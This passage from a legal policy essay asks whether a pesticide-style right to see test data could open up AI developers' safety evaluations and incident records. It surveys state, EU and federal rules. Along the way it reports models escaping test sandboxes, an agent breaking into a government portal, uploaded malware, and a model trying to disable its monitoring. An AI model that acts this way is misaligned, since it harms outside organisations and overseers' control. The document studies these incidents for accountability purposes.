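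The cases therefore support less than Kapczynski proposes. They clearly allow the government to require disclosure in exchange for a licence to sell a dangerous product, if companies know the terms before they submit their data. Where no licence is involved, *Horne* and the Massachusetts case both count against treating market access as a fair exchange for a secret, although *Horne* involved a physical seizure and the Massachusetts case binds only courts in the First Circuit. A law that discloses only particular dangers is easier to defend. Lipez would have upheld that kind of disclosure for cigarettes, and Torruella objected mostly to publishing complete lists. Kapczynski's principle would also cover information that describes a product without revealing any particular danger, but to accept that, courts would have to give *Corn Products* much more weight than they have recently.

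## What AI developers must publish now and what they may withhold

As of December 2026, the United States has no AI counterpart to section 10(d) of FIFRA. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest developers publish some information about the dangers of their models, but all three let developers remove trade secrets first. The three laws share a template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays some of its main requirements until 2028.

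### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten subjects,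 including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and when it uses outside testers. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical report they often publish with a model.

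Unlike FIFRA, SB 53 requires only summaries of the tests. A developer need not publish the instructions its testers gave, the number of runs or the transcripts. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The summaries need not cover tests for smaller harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to one patient. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data.

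A developer does not have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally, because the report is due on release. It must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

### The redaction clause

Subdivision (f) of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the redacted information for five years.

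The developer decides what to remove and does not have to send the full version to anyone. State officials therefore normally read the same redacted document as the public. EPA, by contrast, holds the whole pesticide study and rules on the company's secrecy claim. Like the 1972 pesticide law, SB 53 neither defines "trade secrets" nor lists safety information that developers cannot withhold.

Suppose a large developer runs 500 trials to test whether its new model will help someone make a dangerous virus, and the safeguards fail in 20 of them. The developer might report that the safeguards held in 96 percent of trials. Or it might report only that the remaining risk was below its own threshold, which would arguably count as a summary of the result. It could redact the prompts that defeated the safeguards on public safety grounds, and its method of finding them as a trade secret. A researcher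 who doubted the 96 percent figure could not get the records from the state, because the state would not have them.

The developer may not need to redact much, because it can simply leave an awkward detail out of a summary. The duty to explain redactions would not apply to that omission, so a report with no redactions could be less informative than a detailed one with several.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under these provisions. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but its civil penalties do not apply to them. An unnecessary redaction would presumably violate the law, and one that made a bad result look reassuring might also violate its ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the Attorney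 General would first have to suspect that something was wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the law and tell the Attorney General, and some of these employees will know what their company has redacted.

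### Incidents that only officials see

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

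The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

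The last category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so o1's attempt to disable its monitoring in such a test would not count.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that since SB 53 passed, AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer would usually not have to report such an intrusion if it injured nobody and did modest damage, whereas a pesticide company must report the deaths of five birds of prey.

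The public cannot obtain the incident reports because SB 53 exempts them, along with summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports, from the state's public records law. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits, and the legislature said that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets. That reason is good while an incident is ongoing, but the exemption has no end date, so it would also cover a failure that the developer fixed years ago.

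From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report containing only anonymised totals and no trade secrets. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying anyone. EPA's pesticide database also has faults, but it identifies products by name.

### What New York and Illinois add

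New York's RAISE Act took its present form in March 2026, when Governor Hochul signed the amendments in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Its redaction clause is nearly identical to California's. The act also leaves "trade secrets" undefined, which may cause more trouble in New York, the only state that hasn't adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. A developer's framework must explain its practices "in detail", and the developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The final version dropped the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

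New York also exempts incident reports from public records requests. It tries to exempt summaries of internal risks too, but the exemption refers to summaries required by section 1421, and the requirement is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but someone requesting the summaries could argue that it doesn't cover them.

The state's new AI office may consider further publication requirements without going back to the legislature, including a requirement to publish information about what happened after an incident. The redaction clause applies only to documents that developers publish under section 1421, so the office might also have to decide what developers could withhold from any newly required documents.

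New York and Illinois come a little closer than California to requiring a licence. In either state, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. It contains no test results, and the model doesn't need state approval, so the requirement is much weaker than pesticide registration.

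Illinois also requires independent audits, which the other two laws do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

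The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The audit covers compliance with the section that contains the redaction clause, so an auditor could report that a redaction was unnecessary.

The developer then redacts the auditor's report before publishing it, and sends the state the redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". The Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from records requests, although it never requires a developer to hand one over. A developer may not remove a criticism just because it is embarrassing, but the people who enforce that rule might not see the criticism.

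| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework; report on each released model | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Seen only by officials | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks | The same | The same |
| Who may challenge a redaction | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; an auditor can report it but not sue |
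| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger. They also state expressly that their laws create no private right to sue.

### Full documents for officials in Europe

EU law gives officials much more information than American state laws do. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But the main thing the Act makes developers publish is a summary of the content they used for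 training.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. They have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

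Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Researchers can request documents under the EU's general access rules, but those rules also protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The AI Office can compare a published summary with the original, but outsiders usually cannot, which puts them in much the same position as American toxicologists before 1978.

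### The federal government's unpublished framework

No federal law requires developers to submit frontier models for safety testing or publish the results. They can voluntarily submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly. Some of the testing is classified.

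CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office (2026) published his letter raising the reports with two senior White House officials.

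The administration finished a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release around the beginning of August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

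Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may have them, without any legislation. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

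In its letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the accompanying index. The government withheld the seven-page framework itself on grounds that include national security, a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of its own deliberations, but not commercial confidentiality. It claimed commercial confidentiality for 28 messages naming the "trusted partners" allowed early access to a model, because it had taken the names from developers' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

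A disclosure provision like FIFRA's could overcome the commercial claim, but not necessarily the national security claim, which the government also made for the 28 messages. Pesticide companies objected to disclosure mainly to protect their businesses, so section 10 offers little guidance on test results that the government wants to keep secret.

Congress may also override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. In November, Ziosi still described the federal government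 as grappling with how to regulate frontier AI. CIO Dive mentions an executive order challenging the states' power to regulate AI, but such an order cannot repeal a state statute. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, so if Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own publication rules, developers could again choose what to publish.

### How much developers publish in practice

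When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Much of the law therefore makes an existing practice mandatory. The law also requires the report by the day of release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, before this requirement, and published its safety documentation about three weeks later.

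The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers changed some criteria and added new companies in 2025, so the fall does not prove that individual developers became more secretive. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney each scored 14. The index also covers subjects that may reveal little about safety, such as training data and computing power. But one of the areas where developers scored lowest was what happens after release, including how people use the models and what effects the models have. The state laws do little about this, since developers report the most serious incidents to officials in confidence and need not report the rest.

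How much California's developers publish will also depend on how the state applies the law. Ziosi says that some decisions remain, including how detailed frameworks should be, and that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Stricter guidance on either would give officials more information. The legislature would have to change the exemption for the public to see the incident reports.

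## Which AI safety data a disclosure right could cover

To replace the summaries and redactions under the current state laws with a right like FIFRA's, a legislature would have to list what the public could see. FIFRA's list is a reasonable place to start, because it describes tests in general terms and only its exclusions are specific to chemicals.

### Putting the pesticide rule into AI terms

Section 10(d) of FIFRA, as printed in the U.S. Code, opens the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide. All four terms make sense for an AI evaluation:

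- The objective is the danger the testers were looking for, such as whether a model would help a novice make a virus.
- The methodology includes the version of the model, the tools and safeguards it had, the number of trials and how hard the testers tried.
- The results are the outcomes of all the trials, with the scores and error margins that the testers calculated from them.
- The significance is what the developer concluded, for example that the risk was below the level at which it had promised extra precautions.

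The pesticide rule covers "any test", so under an AI version a developer could not publish only its most reassuring evaluations and withhold the rest. But EPA can release only what companies have sent it. American states receive very little evaluation data, so an AI statute would have to make developers file the full records before anybody could ask for them.

FIFRA's exclusions for manufacturing processes and the identity of inert ingredients are harder to apply to AI. The closest match to a manufacturing process is how a developer trains a model. The closest matches to inert ingredients are the model's architecture, the contents of its training data and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it). Hattingh lists all of these as possible trade secrets. Model weights are an awkward case because they are the finished product, but FIFRA was not written for a product that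 anyone could copy from a file.

The exclusion for "quality control processes" would be too broad if a legislature copied it unchanged into an AI statute. In a pesticide factory, quality control means checking that a batch contains what it should. An AI developer tests a model repeatedly during training and uses the results to decide what to do next, so it could describe almost any safety evaluation as quality control. The statute would have to say that tests of dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards do not count as quality control.

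### Public, excluded and disputed

The table shows one way to sort the main kinds of evaluation data and incident data.

| Item | Treatment | Reason to release | Reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and error margins | Public | They show how dangerous the model seemed and how sure the testers could be | Mostly embarrassment |
| Test conditions | Public | A score means little without them | Some commercial value |
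| How hard testers tried to draw out a capability | Public, except working attack methods | A weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe | Danger; commerce |
| Full transcripts | Disputed | They show behaviour that a score hides | Danger; privacy; test questions |
| Test questions | Excluded while in use | Readers can judge whether the test was any good | Later models could learn them |
| Safeguard designs | Disputed | Outsiders can find weaknesses | Danger |
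| Training methods | Excluded, except an outline of safety training | They may explain a model's behaviour | Commerce |
| Model weights | Excluded | Researchers could run their own tests | Commerce; danger |
| Incident timelines and causes | Public once urgent repairs are complete | Others can avoid the same failure | Danger, usually for a short time |

Test conditions matter more for AI than for pesticides. Toxicologists have fairly settled methods for running a cancer study in rats, while AI evaluation lacks rigorous science, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Two developers can report the same score on tests that have little in common.

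Two developers can also report different scores for equally dangerous models. Suppose one runs 500 trials and its safeguards fail in 20, while another runs 20 trials and has no failures. The second record looks better, but a model whose safeguards fail 14 percent of the time would still have no failures in 20 trials about one time in twenty. A law that made scores public but let developers withhold the number of trials and the effort behind them would reward less careful testing.

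Safety training needs different treatment from safeguards. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations by users or by the model itself. A description of an alignment practice will generally not reveal a specific weakness. The details of a monitoring system might, and a human attacker or a misaligned model could exploit them. The paper covers models that developers use internally, but the distinction applies equally well to models on sale. FIFRA's manufacturing exclusion would hide safety training along with the rest of how a model is made, although the public could learn a good deal about risk from an outline of that training.

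All three of FIFRA's exclusions protect commercial interests. Under section 10(d), danger can only justify releasing more, because EPA can disclose excluded information if people need it to avoid an unreasonable risk. An AI law would sometimes need to withhold information because it is dangerous, and that kind of exclusion should not follow the same rules as one for commercial secrets. Money cannot make up for an epidemic the way it can for a lost trade secret. A developer can agree to publish its own commercial secrets, but its agreement should not decide whether instructions for making a virus go online. A commercial secret may also lose its value when rivals catch up, whereas a dangerous method stays dangerous until somebody fixes the weakness it exploits.

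### Tests that models can learn

Publishing an AI model's test questions can make later tests less reliable, a problem that does not arise with cancer studies in rats. AI models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the internet, so published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which is called contamination. Those models can then recall the answers without having the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

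Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is, which would be a nuisance in a test of dangerous knowledge. It could do more harm in a test of behaviour, because a model trained on published transcripts of honesty tests might behave well whenever it detects such a test and badly elsewhere. Developers can remove known tests from their training data, but paraphrases and online discussions are harder to find, and the company that wrote a test cannot control what its rivals train on.

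The exclusion for test questions protects the accuracy of future tests, so it should end when the developer stops using the questions. Until then, the developer could publish the test's subjects, the number of questions, the grading rules and a few retired questions. It could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the file of questions, so that readers could later confirm that it had released the same file. Some developers might keep claiming that they still use a test, so the statute would need a maximum period for the exclusion, perhaps two years, which only an official could extend.

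### Results that help attackers

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws had been there all along. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

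A literal copy of section 10(d) would handle this badly. The attacks are results of a capability test, and none of the three exclusions covers them, because a flaw in somebody else's cryptography is neither the developer's manufacturing process nor an ingredient of its product. If the right to see test data began when a developer released the model, the attacks would stay secret until release day and then become public, even if nobody had replaced the vulnerable systems.

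Four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The difference suggests that a workable test for a hazard exclusion is whether publication would let someone do serious harm before the people at risk could protect themselves.

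The methods behind the December findings should stay secret for now under that test. The public could still learn that the companies had run the tests, what kind of weakness they had found and which standards were unaffected. The joint statement disclosed roughly that much, but it omitted the dates, which is harder to defend. Readers cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" without knowing when the companies found them. Dates might help an adversary estimate how long a similar search would take, but an official who knew them could at least confirm the claim now and publish the dates later.

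An official would have to review this kind of exclusion regularly, perhaps once a year, because a fixed expiry date would not suit it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, but other organisations may take much longer. If the weaknesses allow someone to decrypt messages, anyone who has stored old traffic could still read it after the move.

### Models that change after the test

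A pesticide's active ingredient is the same chemical in the field as in the laboratory. An AI developer, however, can train a model further after testing it, give it new tools or change its safeguards, often without renaming it. A disclosed result therefore needs to identify the exact version and settings tested. For example, in the cybersecurity tests that led to Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models ran without the safeguards built into the company's released products. Those results show what the underlying model can do, but customers would be using a more restricted version.

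The law also needs a rule for when old results stop being good enough. Charnock and colleagues note that models used inside a company may change continuously, with no obvious moment to report on them. They propose a report whenever the developer's use of such models changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. A rule based on significant change is more informative than a fixed schedule but harder to enforce. It relies on developers to notice the change, and frequent changes might encourage them to rush the reports. A developer whose risks had hardly changed could save work by mostly reaffirming its previous report, while a big jump in capability would call for a full one.

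The simplest way to adapt FIFRA to published AI evaluation data would be to keep each result available permanently, with a dated list of later changes to the model. FIFRA already keeps studies open to disclosure after a registration ends. People could still use an old AI result to check what a developer knew at the time, even if it was a poor guide to the version now on sale.

### Incidents need a separate rule

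Section 10(d) opens to the public both test data and information about a pesticide's effects on any organism. A similar rule for AI would cover much of what developers record about real harm. But incidents raise timing problems that evaluations usually do not, and two sets of cases from 2026 show where a disclosure right would have helped.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from government emails and text messages. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients'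 records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Five days later, OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The emails became public in late November because a senator had asked for them.

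California's incident rule would probably not have required a report, since the breach caused no death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. If a statute had instead required OpenAI to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system within 15 days of discovery, officials would have known by 27 August, two weeks earlier than they did. If OpenAI had claimed confidentiality and received the 30 days' notice before disclosure that FIFRA provides, the public would have learned of the breach on 26 September, three days after Albanese's announcement. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, those dates would have been 15 August and 14 September.

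The disclosure right would have done little to make the breach public sooner. But the public would have received one record of the agent's task, its missing safeguards and the dates, without depending on a prime minister's announcement or a senator's request. The longest delay, nearly eight weeks, came before OpenAI documented the breach. A right of access cannot release records of an incident that the developer has not noticed, so the statute would also have to make developers search their logs.

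A disclosure right would also need a separate duty to warn the victim, because a report to an American regulator would not by itself get an Australian website fixed. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability only on 15 September, so publishing the technical details on 14 September could have helped others break in. The record could have included the agency's name and the date but left out the method until the agency had fixed the portal.

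On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. This disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, noted that one model had uploaded malware, which 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but someone had set it up wrongly.

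That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of others. While preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), the wider search found nothing else as serious.

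A 15-day deadline would have done little to speed up Anthropic's reporting, since it published the first three cases soon after looking for them. A disclosure right would have let outsiders test its conclusions. The 481 million transcripts are too many for people to read, and many may contain private or hazardous material. But researchers could examine the search instructions, the complete transcripts of the four break-ins except for dangerous details, and a sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared. The sample would let them estimate how many incidents Claude might have missed.

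In a fifth case, the tester published first. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, 80 days later. A disclosure rule should therefore cover records held by outside testers and set separate deadlines for facts and explanations. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provisionally attributed the incidents to poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two are interpretations, and a reader would need the transcripts to judge them.

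All these incidents happened in training or testing, and at least two involved versions of models that were never on sale. If the right began only when a developer released a model, as FIFRA's begins with registration, it could fail to cover them. The incident itself should therefore trigger the duty to disclose. American law has no general duty of this kind. In September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public unless the behaviour involves something like a data breach, harm to consumers or a material loss to investors.

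### Who decides on a redaction

Developers and officials will disagree about which pages a legislature's list covers, however carefully it is written. Hattingh proposed two changes to the 2025 state bills that would also suit a broader disclosure right.

One option is to bar developers from redacting information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact that information for other reasons, such as public safety, and could keep trade secrets that matter less to the public. Hattingh thinks nobody can list all the critical information in advance, but would allow the law to name some categories. For instance, the law might always exempt model weights from disclosure and always require developers to describe their safety tests well enough for readers to judge the tests. Other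 laws already limit trade secrecy in this way. California denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require disclosure of safety information about oil tanks even if it is a trade secret.

The other change is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the state's attorney general, with a justification for each.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
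3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can answer and suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer's document comes out with whatever changes result.

Hattingh leaves open who should have to prove what, whether the review should be compulsory, and whether an independent body should conduct it instead. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition for a challenge, which would be a useful addition.

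As drafted, the limit applies only to trade secrecy claims, so a developer who expected to lose such a claim could justify the same redaction on cybersecurity or public safety grounds. The review should therefore cover every redaction, and the developer should have to prove that any danger it claims is real. Evaluating that proof would require biologists and security specialists, whom an attorney general's office may not have.

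The procedure also needs deadlines. EPA's rule, which gives a company 15 working days to justify a claim or lose it, would suit commercial redactions. For dangerous information, a developer that misses the deadline should be fined rather than lose the claim, since the public would bear the harm if an attack method were released.

### Will developers test less?

A broad disclosure right could lead developers to look less closely for bad news. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices, because they would have to reveal what they found. A company could also commission easier tests, keep conclusions out of writing or have lawyers approve every sentence.

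Disclosure could also reveal too much, because a patient attacker might combine several individually harmless items to work out how a safeguard operates. Publication might speed up competition too. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer revealed it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Developers might also point to competitors with weaker practices to excuse their own.

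Charnock and colleagues think these risks are mostly manageable if the public gets general summaries, and regulators and trusted outsiders get the details. They add that developers benefit from finding weaknesses early, and mention a METR researcher who found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. But their solution resembles the pesticide industry's old offer of summaries, which nobody could verify. Charnock and colleagues concede that AI reports have much the same problem, though they believe developers have only weak incentives to mislead.

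FIFRA deals better with the worry that disclosure will make companies less candid, because EPA decides which studies to require and companies must report certain tests that they stop early. Without a list of required tests, an AI law would be much easier to evade. An AI law could at least require a few standard evaluations and make developers register each one before running it, so that a missing result would be obvious.

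Informal experiments are harder to cover because engineers may run thousands of them and learn most from the ones that go wrong. A sensible disclosure right would cover only the tests a developer uses to decide whether to release a model or rely on it internally, and any result that reveals a serious danger. Some developers would still avoid looking for problems outside the required tests. Lawmakers would be accepting that loss in return for results that outsiders could check.

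### One report, line by line

Suppose the developer in our example, whose safeguards failed in 20 of 500 trials, files a report on a new model. It must now apply a disclosure rule that excludes information too dangerous to release and adopts Hattingh's limit on trade secret claims.

| What the report contains | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test's purpose: to see whether the model would help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus | Public | Objective |
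| The version tested, and a note that the released model had two more weeks of training | Public | Test conditions |
| A failure rate of 4 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error from 2.6 to 6.1 percent | Public | Result |
| Four biologists spent 60 hours each writing requests | Public | Effort |
| The requests and answers in the 20 failures | Excluded | Danger |
| Transcripts of the other 480 trials | Excluded until the developer retires the test; a few examples public | Contamination |
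| The rules a filter uses to block requests | Excluded; general description public | Danger |
| The mixture of data used to train the model | Excluded | Commerce |
| A paragraph about software that rewrites the biologists' requests | Contested | The developer claims a trade secret |
| The conclusion that the failure rate is below the developer's limit of 5 percent | Public | Significance |

Readers can already make a useful criticism from the public lines. The developer concludes that the failure rate is below 5 percent, but the margin of error extends to 6.1 percent, so the true rate could be above the limit. The released model might also behave differently from the tested one because of its extra training.

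The developer has blacked out the whole paragraph about the rewriting software, arguing that a rival could copy the idea. The reviewing official reads the original and asks how many attempts each trial included, because the published success rate of 4 percent could describe a weak safeguard or a much stronger one. If each trial was a single attempt, and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who tried 50 times would get through about 87 percent of the time. If the software made up to 50 attempts in each trial, an attacker who tried that many times would get through only 4 percent of the time.

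The official decides that the public needs to know the number of attempts, even if it is a trade secret. The developer offers to publish a sentence saying that the software rewrote each request up to 50 times and stopped when one succeeded, but asks to withhold the rewriting rules. The official agrees, because the rules would help attackers and add little to a reader's understanding of the result. The published report says that the rules were withheld because they are dangerous and that this decision will be reviewed in a year. The developer has 30 days to go to court if it changes its mind about publishing the sentence.

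## Free-riding by rival AI developers and whether compensation would work

The developer in the last example paid four biologists for 240 hours of work, and its rivals can now read the results for free. If every safety test worked like that, each company might wait for another to pay. McGarity and Shapiro (1980) favoured disclosure in *The Trade Secret Status of Health and Safety Testing Information*. But according to the summary in *Regulation*, a magazine the Cato Institute now publishes, they accepted that the maker of an unpatented chemical might be unable to recover the cost of its studies unless competitors had to do the same tests.

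They still thought secrecy did more harm. It led to duplicate tests, some on human subjects, and kept researchers from findings they could have built on. Lyndon (1993), in *Secrecy and Innovation in Tort Law and Regulation*, doubts that trade secrecy encourages innovation as much as lawyers assume, and notes that its usefulness varies with the technology and the competition. An argument about pesticides may therefore fail when applied to AI, or it may be stronger.

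### What a rival could gain

A rival that reads a company's safety data might skip its own tests, learn how to build a better product, or find out what the company plans to do next.

The main worry with pesticides was that rivals would skip tests. A generic weedkiller contains the same chemical as the original, so a rat study of one applies to both. But AI models from different developers differ in their training data, methods and safeguards. A test showing that one company's model refuses to help make a virus is very little evidence of how another company's model would respond. A developer could use a rival's good result as an excuse not to test, but it would know no more about its own model's dangers than before.

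A more serious concern is that rivals could learn how to build a better product. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending on AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of that went on the final training runs for released models, and most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and basic research. A competitor that learned what had worked could therefore copy the results for a fraction of the cost.

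AI developers also have fewer legal protections than pesticide makers. Musser explains that patents do not cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm, and that model weights probably lack the human author that copyright requires. Trade secrecy is often their only protection. McGarity and Shapiro could reassure manufacturers that they still had their patents, but that reassurance is much weaker for AI companies.

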